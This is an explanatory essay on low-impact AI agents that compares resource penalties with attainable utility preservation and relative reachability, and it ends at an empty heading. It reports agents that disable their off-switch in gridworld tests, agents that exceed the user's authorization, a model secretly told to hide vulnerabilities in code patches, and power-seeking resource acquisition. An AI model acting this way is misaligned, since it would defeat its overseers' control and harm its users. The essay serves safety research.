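# Resource Use as a Proxy for Impact in Low-Impact AI Agents

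## What is a low-impact agent, and why penalize its use of resources?

A low-impact agent is an AI system whose designers want it to finish its task while changing little else in the world. "Agent" here means any program that chooses actions to bring about a result, such as a robot that moves boxes, software that answers email, or a hypothetical machine far more capable than either. Low impact attracted AI safety researchers because it looked easier to specify than good behaviour in general. A designer who cannot list everything people value might still build a machine that leaves most of it alone. But measuring how much a machine changes has also turned out to be hard. As a cruder approach, the designer could penalize the agent for the compute, money, time, energy and materials it uses, and hope that an agent that uses little also disturbs little.

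### Why a small task can call for unlimited effort

Theoretical work usually treats an agent as a maximizer. In a simple version from *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), the designer writes a function that scores outcomes. The program estimates the expected score of each available action, which is the probability-weighted average over its possible outcomes, and outputs an action with a high estimate.

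His example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who took it from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps carrying water until the workshop floods. In *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky gives the broomstick a modest objective, which is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, adds a deadline of 1pm and counts the cauldron as full at 90%. The goal now concerns one cauldron and a few hours, and extra water can't raise the score above 1.

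The flood happens anyway because the broomstick maximizes *expected* score and never becomes certain that it has succeeded. Its camera may be faulty, or its memory corrupt. An agent that follows Cromwell's rule, a maxim of probability theory, never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to any matter of fact, so it always has some doubt left to reduce. Suppose the broomstick puts the probability of a full cauldron at 0.999, and another bucket would raise it to 0.9995. The bucket after that might add 0.00025, and the next 0.000125. The broomstick keeps carrying buckets for these tiny gains because its objective doesn't penalize effort, although, as Soares puts it, we wanted the system to "not try too hard".

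One repair is to change the decision rule instead of the objective. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score clears a threshold, say 0.95, and has no reason to look for a better one. Arbital's entry treats this as real progress, because ever more laborious plans no longer keep counting as better. But the rule doesn't require restraint. Flooding the workshop also clears 0.95, and so does a plan that fills the cauldron and destroys the world after 1pm. The entry calls the first fault an excess of effort and the second an excess of impact. A resource penalty acts directly on effort, but it is much less obvious whether it also acts on impact.

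### What a direct measure of impact needs

A side effect is a change that the agent causes but its task did not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with two examples in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one, an agent crossing a room as fast as it can breaks a vase on the shortest path. In the other, an agent breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither the vase nor the eggs can be put back together, but only the broken vase is a side effect, because the first agent could have walked around it by taking slightly longer.

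An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an action changes things, compared with a baseline. The designer multiplies the number by some factor and subtracts it from the agent's objective. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write this as

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ is the impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters relative to the task. They want $u$ to have an upper bound that the agent can approach without much difficulty, so that no enormous success can pay for an enormous disruption. $R$ has no such bound. With a suitable factor, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the few seconds saved, while the penalty for breaking the eggs does not exceed the reward for the omelette.

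All of this requires a way to compute $R$. According to *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), the designer needs a baseline, a measure of difference, and a model that predicts what an action will do.

The baseline is the world used for comparison. The most obvious choice is the state of the world when the agent started up, but this can give the agent a reason to interfere with what others do. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt restaurant where a hungry customer is about to eat a dish of sushi. Eating is irreversible and moves the world away from its starting state, so the agent does better by taking the dish off the belt. Another possible baseline is the world in which the agent never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein propose something close to this, comparing against the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. This baseline gives the agent a reason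 to undo its own work. If an agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt, it puts the vase back after collecting the reward, because the vase breaks in the comparison world. The no-op baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing at this step, removes that incentive because each action is penalized only once, when the agent takes it. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that for an agent driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash.

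The difference is harder still to measure, because every action physically changes everything else a little. Even moving a hand shifts distant atoms. A count of displaced matter would therefore be large for every action, and it would also rank actions absurdly. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, enough to alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial next to that if impact were measured by displaced mass. People reject this ranking because they care about human lives and not about small changes in orbits, so a usable measure has to include some of that judgment.

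Armstrong and Levinstein try to rely on as little judgment as possible. They would describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalize the agent according to how much switching it on changes the probabilities of their values. They hope that no agent could gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve goals other than its own.

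Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the AI's own electricity consumption from their list of quantities because it is too directly connected with whether the AI is on. They would allow the consumption of the surrounding region, provided the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise. This early proposal for measuring impact directly therefore leaves out the number that a resource penalty would rely on. The exclusion is understandable, because an agent's electricity consumption shows that the agent was running, but not that anything else changed.

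The predictive model is the remaining difficulty, because both the baseline and the deviation from it are forecasts, and some systems are hard to predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They think this should not count as high impact, since many small accidents could have had the same result, so they look at what an observer could predict beforehand. Lindner and colleagues argue that better prediction makes one problem worse, because the more consequences an agent can foresee, the more even its ordinary movements count as deviations, until doing nothing looks best. Naiff and Goel add that an agent that computes its impact from its own model has an incentive to alter the model.

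### Putting a meter in place of the measure

A resource penalty is an amount subtracted from the agent's objective for each unit of compute, money, time, energy or material:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} - c \cdot k.$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task, $k$ is the quantity of the resource used, and $c$ is the penalty per unit. If the designer penalizes the use of several resources, each has its own $c$.

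The formula has the same shape as Armstrong and Levinstein's, with $k$ in place of impact. Resource use is therefore a proxy, an easily measured quantity that the designer uses in place of one that is hard to measure. The proxy is attractive because it leaves the designer less to build. An idle agent uses little or nothing, so the baseline is roughly zero and finding the difference from it takes only subtraction. The agent still has to predict its own resource use when it plans, but computing the penalty doesn't require forecasting the weather or an election, because a meter supplies the figure afterwards. The designer also doesn't have to judge which changes matter, since a kilowatt-hour counts the same whether the agent uses it near a vase or in an empty room.

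Penalizing resource use does keep the broomstick from fetching extra buckets. If each bucket carries a penalty of 0.0001, the broomstick stops after the third, because the fourth would add only about 0.00006 to the probability of success.

Choosing $c$ is no easier than choosing $\mu$. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a $\mu$ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the useful range may be narrow or missing: a designer might lower $\mu$ in a million small steps while the AI still does nothing, then find that the next step makes it dangerous. A meter doesn't remove this risk, because it makes the penalty easy to compute at any setting but doesn't show which settings are safe.

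### Saving money, limiting effort and limiting impact

People who build agents already penalize them for using resources, mostly in order to save resources. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains a language model to plan chemical syntheses by working backwards from a target molecule to available building blocks. A complete route earns 1.0. The training scheme deducts 0.02 for every call to a prediction model beyond the twentieth, up to a maximum of 0.3, so calls after the 35th add no penalty. It makes a similar deduction for routes with too many steps. A failed search scores −1.0 or worse, so the agent always scores higher by finding a route than by giving up, however many calls it makes. This is a sensible way to encourage efficient search. It wasn't proposed as a limit on the agent's impact on the world, and it would be useless as one, because the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop after the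 35th call.

Limiting effort is a separate aim, which the broomstick illustrates. A designer with free water and electricity would still want the buckets to stop. Limiting impact is a third aim, and it concerns the state of the workshop afterwards, regardless of how much the agent spent or how hard it tried. A single penalty can serve all three aims in some settings, which makes them easy to confuse. But evidence that a penalty lowers the bill or makes an agent stop sooner does not show that it limits the agent's impact. Resource use is a good proxy for impact only if penalizing it achieves this third aim.

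Recent tests of language-model agents give some reason to distinguish effort from impact. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) examined 6,864 runs and found that agents exceeded the user's authorization in 19.2% of them. A paired comparison of low-effort and high-effort runs on the same tasks found no significant overall difference (p = 0.77). This evidence is suggestive at most, because an effort setting is not a penalty on resource use, exceeding authorization is not the same as having a large impact, and failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Still, if low effort alone kept agents within their authorization, we would expect the comparison to show some sign of it.

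### Two ways for the proxy to fail

A resource penalty can fail to discourage an action that has a large impact but uses few resources. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks in which an agent can do what the user asked and also do something the user did not authorize, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. Of 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included such a violation. Sending a message to the wrong recipient takes about as much compute as sending it to the right one, so a penalty on compute gives the agent hardly any reason to prefer the right one. In the vase example, a penalty on time gives the agent more reason to walk through the vase, because walking around it takes longer.

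The proxy can also penalize harmless actions. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools over several steps, penalizes surplus tool calls. It found that penalizing every call beyond the number in the reference solution was too harsh on complex tasks, where an agent may legitimately need to explore or gather information first. It therefore allows some extra calls, so a task with four reference calls permits six before any penalty applies. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools altogether instead of learning which calls are worth making. Looking something up usually changes very little, and it may prevent harm, for example by showing the agent that it is about to delete the wrong file.

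Both failures can occur in a single decision. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for its rate of production, minus a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Mass, like resource use, is easy to measure. Suppose two reactions yield the product equally fast, but one releases a small amount of toxic waste and the other releases a large amount of oxygen. The penalty is larger for the oxygen, so the system chooses the toxic reaction. Increasing the penalty per unit of mass does not help, because the system still prefers the toxic reaction until the penalty is so high that the plant shuts down.

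## How does attainable utility preservation measure impact?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how an action changes what the agent could later achieve. Poison in a river makes any goal that involves living fish harder to achieve, while extra oxygen in the air leaves almost every goal as achievable as before. If the designer has included goals that involve living fish, AUP penalizes the poison more. A penalty on the mass of waste treats the oxygen as worse because mass does not measure harm.

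### The calculation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) sets out the standard version of attainable utility preservation. The designer first chooses some auxiliary goals, which the agent uses only for measurement. Each goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to situations and actions. The agent estimates its attainable utility for each goal, which is the total reward it could collect from now on if it dropped its task and pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for slightly less.

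The agent makes this estimate twice for every action it considers, once assuming that it takes the action and once assuming that it takes the no-op. It then adds up the differences, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action, $\varnothing$ the no-op, and $Q_i$ the attainable utility for auxiliary goal $i$. The units are arbitrary, since doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty without changing anything in the world. So the agent divides by the total it could attain after the no-op, which works as long as the auxiliary rewards are positive:

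$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Krakovna and colleagues write the measure as an average over the goals instead of a sum, but averaging both the numerator and denominator leaves the fraction unchanged.

Take the robot that has to cross a room with a vase on the shortest path, and treat each route as a single action. Suppose the designer gives it three auxiliary goals, with these invented attainable utilities:

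| Auxiliary goal | After the no-op | Through the vase | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the vase | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Reach the charging dock | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Keep the floor clean | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sum of absolute changes | | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Divided by 2.00 | | 0.50 | 0.025 |

Suppose the direct route earns a task reward of 1 and the slower route earns 0.95. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the direct route scores $1 - 0.335 = 0.665$ and the slower one scores about 0.933, so the robot takes the slower route around the vase.

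The charging dock contributes to both penalties even though the robot ends up closer to it. Likewise, if picking up a spare battery raised each attainable utility by 0.2, the changes would sum to 0.6 and the scaled penalty would be 0.3. This would be twelve times the penalty for the careful route, even though nothing in the room would be worse.

### Why count gains as impact?

Turner proposed AUP in 2018, and his reason for counting gains comes from how he defined impact. He suggested that a bad impact on people is a decrease in their ability to achieve their goals, so impact in general is any change in that ability, including an increase. He thought earlier proposals had gone wrong by looking for impact in particle positions or the values of a list of variables. On his account, making one paperclip has a small impact because the agent still has nearly all its energy for other things, but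 turning the planet into paperclips has a huge impact because almost nothing else remains possible.

An action can reduce or increase an agent's ability to achieve other goals. If an agent is at C on a line of points A, B, C and D and can move one point per turn, stepping to B means it can no longer reach D on the next turn. This is an opportunity cost, because pursuing one goal uses up time or materials that could have served another. Other actions, such as acquiring energy or inventing a widely applicable algorithm, make many goals easier at once. The thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to take such actions. Turner wanted an impact measure to discourage both using up possibilities and accumulating power, so attainable utility preservation takes the absolute value of the change in ability.

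He supported this with a theorem he called "no free attainable utility". Let $u_A$ be the agent's own utility function, which gives each possible history of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of all such functions that a computer could calculate. By this theorem, an action that changes how well the agent can score on $u_A$, compared with the no-op, also changes how well it can score on at least one other function in $\mathcal{U}$.

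To prove this, suppose the action improves the agent's prospects under $u_A$. The agent controls its later actions either way, so the improvement must come from a higher probability of observations that $u_A$ scores highly. The agent's prospects also improve under any other function that scores those observations highly, and $\mathcal{U}$ is so large that it must contain one. The argument for a decrease is similar.

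This depends heavily on $\mathcal{U}$ containing every computable function. A designer who picks thirty auxiliary goals can't be sure of including the affected function. Even with the full set, half of $u_A$ is a distinct computable function, and any action that changes the agent's prospects for $u_A$ also changes its prospects for half of $u_A$. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the penalty is nonzero, which is weaker than its name suggests because the penalty could still be negligible.

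Turner acknowledged that the theorem alone doesn't make AUP penalize every important action. In his theoretical version, the agent sums over all of $\mathcal{U}$, giving more weight to functions with shorter programs. No real agent could compute this sum. He argued informally that if a change seems large without reference to particular human values, it should change the attainable utility of many simple functions, which have most of the weight. This argument seems plausible only for changes that are large in this impersonal sense.

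Turner's definition concerns people's ability to achieve their goals, but every $Q_i$ in his formula describes the *agent's* ability. He acknowledged this substitution, which he made because people's attainable utilities are complicated to calculate and he expected the agent's to produce better behaviour. AUP is therefore also a proxy for impact. An email agent that cancels its user's flight loses almost none of its own abilities, so it would incur little penalty unless some auxiliary goal concerned the user's travel.

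### A paperclip as the unit of impact

A designer also has to decide how much change is acceptable, which is hard to judge intuitively from a raw sum of attainable utilities. In 2018, Turner proposed defining a unit of impact using a device that spends a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever it receives a signal. At each step, the agent estimates the AUP penalty for triggering the device, and this estimate is the unit. The designer chooses a budget of $N$ units, and the agent divides each penalty by $N$ times the unit.

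Suppose triggering the device would incur a penalty of 0.00002 and the designer sets $N$ to 50. The budget is then 0.001. An action with a penalty of 0.002 has a scaled penalty of 2, which is more than the agent could gain, because its utility function never exceeds 1. Doing nothing always has zero penalty, so the agent prefers to do nothing.

An agent could try to get around the budget by making paperclips more consequential, since a larger unit makes everything else look smaller. To counter this, Turner proposed adding a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to enlarge the unit, and using the smallest non-zero unit the agent has calculated so far.

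This gives resource use a limited role. The energy used to make one paperclip helps set the size of the unit, but the agent isn't penalized per joule. Deleting a database might take less energy than making a paperclip and still exceed the whole budget if it changed enough attainable utilities. In 2019, Turner and colleagues kept the option of scaling the penalty by some mild action, though their experiments used the total in the formula above.

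### Relative reachability counts only losses

The main rival to AUP at the time was relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues. It uses states of the world where AUP uses goals. The reachability $\rho(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks with the number of steps it needs. If the agent can never get there, reachability is 0. The measure compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$ and averages the losses over the set $S$ of all states:

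$$d_{\text{RR}}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(\rho(s'_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s),\, 0\bigr).$$

Relative reachability averages over states, which makes it sensitive to the size of an irreversible change. It rises with each vase the agent breaks, because each broken vase puts more states out of reach. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, reaches its maximum when the first vase breaks, so breaking another ninety-nine does not increase it.

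AUP can reproduce much of relative reachability if the designer supplies one auxiliary goal per state. The remaining difference is that relative reachability uses a $\max$, which discards every gain in reachability. An agent that accumulates money or tools can usually reach more states than before, so relative reachability does not penalize it for accumulating them.

Whether a measure penalizes gains also affects whether people can switch the agent off. If an agent expects to be shut down unless it intervenes, disabling its off-switch increases what it can achieve relative to doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a baseline in which the agent never acted. Agents that counted only decreases disabled the switch, whether the measure used states or goals, while agents that counted changes in both directions left it alone. They note that counting both makes it harder for the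 agent to bring about improvements that people want. A later variant of AUP penalizes only gains, the opposite of relative reachability.

### The 2019 gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time or stays put. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, usually by reaching a goal square. The researchers also kept a performance score, hidden from the agent, and subtracted 2 from it if the agent caused the side effect they were looking for.

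The experiments compared seven conditions. The standard agent had no impact penalty, and another agent used relative reachability. The full attainable utility preservation (AUP) agent had a perfect model of the room and simulated what would happen if it acted and then waited. Model-free AUP learned from experience and looked only one step ahead. Three other versions each changed one part of full AUP. One used the starting state as its baseline, one used the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted ("inaction"), and one counted only decreases in attainable utility.

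| Gridworld | Side effect to avoid | Conditions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Standard |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing human | Standard |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Standard, relative reachability, model-free AUP, starting-state AUP, decrease-only AUP |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt | Relative reachability, inaction AUP |
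| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | Starting-state AUP |

Only full AUP passed all five tests. Model-free AUP failed the off-switch test because of its short horizon. For example, suppose a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. The goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step, because it could still disable the switch on the next. The measured change is 1, but the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. Simulating a longer wait reveals the shutdown and restores the large penalty.

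Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, usually thirty at a time, by giving every state a number between 0 and 1. Surprisingly, these goals protected the crate even though none of them meant anything like "leave the crate alone", and in a separate check, as few as five were enough. If the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve another, we would expect to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate. The result suggests that these abilities rise and fall together, at least in rooms this small, where a random goal assigns a number to every possible state.

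The experiments give weaker evidence for preferring goals to states. Turner and colleagues themselves expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the no-op baseline and counted gains. Krakovna and colleagues also found that both measures performed well with a stepwise no-op baseline on three tasks involving sushi, a vase and a box. The choice of baseline and whether a measure counts gains seem to explain most of the difference in the table.

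Neither set of experiments compared AUP with a resource penalty, but the box task comes close. It resembles the crate task, and the agent loses one point for every move. With no impact penalty, the agent took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner. The movement penalty did not prevent this because the safe path was longer. Adding either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty brought performance close to the best possible.

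### What AUP needs that a meter does not

Unlike an electricity meter, AUP needs auxiliary goals, and random ones may not be enough in a world with too many states to assign a number to each. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few relevant goals would be enough. For example, a factory robot could first learn to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then use those skills to notice when a new task threatens those abilities. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* objects that if the goals have to reflect which side effects matter, choosing them again requires specifying what people value.

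The agent also has to know how well it could achieve each goal from any state it might reach. Even in tiny rooms, Turner and colleagues trained it for 6,000 episodes, and it explored at random for the first 4,000. Relative reachability is even harder to compute because its exact form requires the distance between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider intractable beyond gridworlds. AUP needs only one value function per goal. Later experiments extended it to SafeLife, a more complex simulated environment, but the agent still has to learn its value functions before the penalty is meaningful.

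Even when the software has a no-op action, doing nothing may be a poor baseline, as with the car that crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Simulated waiting also has a problem. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The simulation has it do nothing after take-off, so it can't include the landing.

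Even when the no-op is safe, comparing actions against it can remove a useful incentive. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards would save the vase but wouldn't reduce that penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close it.

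AUP also needs a penalty weight, as a resource penalty does. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal square ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary attainable utility to zero, which made the scaled penalty exactly 1. The agent's net reward for reaching the goal was therefore $1 - \lambda$, so it never went there when $\lambda$ was above 1. When $\lambda$ was very small, the agent pushed the crate into the corner again. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering $\lambda$ until the agent becomes useful. This worked in a room where mistakes did no harm, but elsewhere it carries the risk that Armstrong and Levinstein saw in lowering $\mu$.

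### Setting the weight from observed failures

Overman and Bayati (2026) address both the value functions and the weight in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep AUP's sum of absolute differences but replace each $Q_i$ with an arbitrary score, such as a small language model's rating of how safe an action looks. The agent's penalty is the total difference between the scores for its action and the scores for a designated safe action. This makes the method usable with language models, for which nobody has a list of attainable utilities. It also means that the penalty now measures how differently the two actions are scored, which need not reflect any change in what someone could achieve.

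The weight adjusts itself after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action turned out badly and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the failure rate the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a failure raises the weight by 0.285 and a success lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen successes cancel one failure, which corresponds to a failure rate of 5%. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate can't exceed the target if the safe action never fails, the reviewers' scores always separate it from the alternatives, and the agent learns the true outcome each time.

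In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, using a small, medium or large number of turns. Half the time, on average, the experimenters secretly told it to hide a vulnerability in the patch with the most turns. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch with only four random files for context. Always choosing the patch with the most turns solved 29.0% of the issues but deployed a vulnerability in 55.0% of cases. Always choosing the one with the fewest turns solved 12.0% and deployed no vulnerabilities. With a target of 5%, the method deployed vulnerabilities in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the issues. With a target of 25%, it deployed vulnerabilities in 21.0% of cases and solved 19.7% of the issues.

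Hitting the target failure rate is weaker evidence that the reviewers are good than it looks, because the update rule pushes the rate towards the target even when they are mediocre. In a replication with GPT-5.4 models and a 10% target, a single reviewer produced a failure rate of 12.2%, and ten produced 9.7%. Review quality has more effect on how much useful work survives, but at the 5% target the gain over always choosing the shortest attempt was only 2.3 percentage points.

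The link between low compute and safety in this test comes from the test's design, so it gives no evidence that agents do less damage when they use less compute. The safe action used the least compute, and the experimenters made it safe by never sabotaging it. They never sabotaged the medium attempts either, so a simple cap on turns would have kept out every planted vulnerability.

A second test used text adventure games with annotated ethical violations. In *Pendragon Rising*, a target of 10% reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2% of steps and kept 76% of the reward. The games lack a no-op, so Overman and Bayati instead used the available action with the fewest violations, which requires a way to count violations beforehand.

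They also compared the method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with the fixed weight, at nearly equal rates of harm (about 22.5% and 22.9% of steps). The fixed weight made the agent too cautious in winter, when it once waited for 33 steps in a row.

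The adjustable weight is tuned using failures, so some failures have to happen and someone has to recognize them afterward. Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. A target of 5% allows about five failures per hundred actions, and if every failure counts as 1, the update rule treats one that ruins a company the same as one that breaks a web page.

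## Why would resource use go together with impact?

In Overman and Bayati's software test, low compute went with safety because the experimenters set it up that way. In ordinary use, a designer needs another reason to expect an agent that uses few resources to have little impact. Two arguments might provide one. They start from opportunity cost and instrumental convergence, the same ideas that led Turner to count both losses and gains as impact.

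Opportunity cost concerns the *use* of a resource, while instrumental convergence concerns its *acquisition*. Use and acquisition change attainable utility in opposite directions, since an agent can achieve less after burning fuel and more after acquiring it.

### What spending takes away

Suppose a robot has a battery with 10 units of charge, and its designer has given it three auxiliary goals: heating a room, pumping water and lighting a yard. Suppose also that its attainable utility for each goal equals the fraction of the charge that remains. A task that uses $k$ units then lowers each attainable utility by $k/10$. The changes sum to $3k/10$, and the total after the no-op is 3, so the scaled AUP penalty is

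$$\frac{3k/10}{3} = \frac{k}{10}.$$

In this toy world, if the designer sets $c = \lambda/10$, a resource penalty subtracts exactly what AUP subtracts, and nobody has to compute an attainable utility.

This match depends on the details of the example. With 1,000 units in the battery, using $k$ of them would change attainable utility a hundredth as much, so the right $c$ depends on how much charge the robot has. And if a charger refills the battery before the robot could start on anything else, its attainable utilities barely change, but the meter still records $k$ units used.

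Some goals also need a minimum amount of the resource. If the robot has 10 units and driving to town takes 7, it can use 3 and still make the trip, but using a fourth makes the trip impossible. For this goal, a fixed penalty per unit is too high for the first three units and much too low for the fourth. But if there are hundreds of goals, with minimums spread across the whole range, each unit used removes roughly the same number of goals from the robot's reach, and a fixed penalty is about right. Resource use therefore matches impact better when the resource has many uses.

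Opportunity cost also arises when there is no resource use to measure. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones incurs it at nearly every real choice, because moving towards one possibility delays another. A robot that breaks a vase gives up every goal that involves the vase but uses hardly any battery charge.

All of this concerns the robot's own prospects. If the robot draws on a supply it shares with people, its use also reduces what people can do. That reduction is closer to what the designer cares about, and a market price might give an estimate of it.

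### Why control of resources counts as power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that the phrase refers to proposed patterns of behaviour, not instincts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. He defined a convergent instrumental goal as one that would, if achieved, raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it (quoted in Tarsney, 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). His candidates include self-preservation, cognitive enhancement and resource acquisition (*The Veto Variable*, 2026).

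Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case in which a machine turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The machine needs the planet only as material, and its impact consists of using that material.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits Bostrom's definition into two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

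This distinction makes the debate much less important for a resource penalty. The correlation between resources and attainable utility requires only Goal Realization. If more money would make nearly every auxiliary goal easier to achieve, then acquiring money is a high-impact action by AUP's standard, whether or not any agent is inclined to do it. Goal Pursuit matters for predicting how often agents would acquire resources if nobody penalized them. Thorstad mainly argues against an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and the case for a resource penalty doesn't depend on that claim.

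### From resources to options

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built an early formal model of resource-using agents in 2016. As Tarsney describes it, the agent's environment consists of separate regions, and the agent decides how to allocate resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how the allocation at one time step produces the resources for the next.

Suppose an agent has 10 units of resources and cares only about its own region, where each unit raises its score by 1. A neighbouring region, to which it is indifferent, holds 5 units, and extracting them uses up 2. The agent strips the neighbouring region because it then finishes with 13 units instead of 10. If extraction used up 6, it would finish with only 9, so it would leave the region alone. The calculation is the same for any goal that resources serve. But it depends heavily on the rules, including the absence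 of anyone who might fight back, and Tarsney objects that results with such specific assumptions give limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced resources with options. Their setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states and actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. They define the power of a state $s$ as

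$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the attainable utility at $s$ under reward function $R$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. Power is average attainable utility across many possible goals. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite.

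Suppose an agent with no money can reach only one final state, and each coin it acquires opens one more. Draw the reward for each final state at random between 0 and 1. With no coins, the agent takes what it gets, which averages 1/2. With one coin, it picks the better of two states. Both rewards are below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so the better one averages

$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^2)\,dx = \frac{2}{3}.$$

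The coin has raised the agent's power from 1/2 to 2/3 without anyone having to know what the agent wants.

Each additional coin helps less than the one before. With $n$ reachable states the average is $n/(n+1)$, so the first coin raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 1/6. The second coin adds 1/12 and the tenth only 1/132, which is 22 times less than the first. A fixed penalty per coin would therefore change in the right direction but by badly wrong amounts.

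AUP's penalty has the same ingredients. If the designer draws $n$ auxiliary goals from $\mathcal{D}$, and $\Delta Q_i$ is the change in attainable utility for goal $i$, then

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta Q_i\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|\Delta Q_i\right|.$$

The left side is the change in average attainable utility, and the right side is AUP's penalty before scaling, divided by the number of goals. An action can't change the average much without incurring a large penalty. But it can incur a penalty without changing the average, if it helps half the goals and hurts the other half equally. AUP's penalty therefore includes opportunity costs that cancel out in the average used to measure power.

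### What the theorems assume

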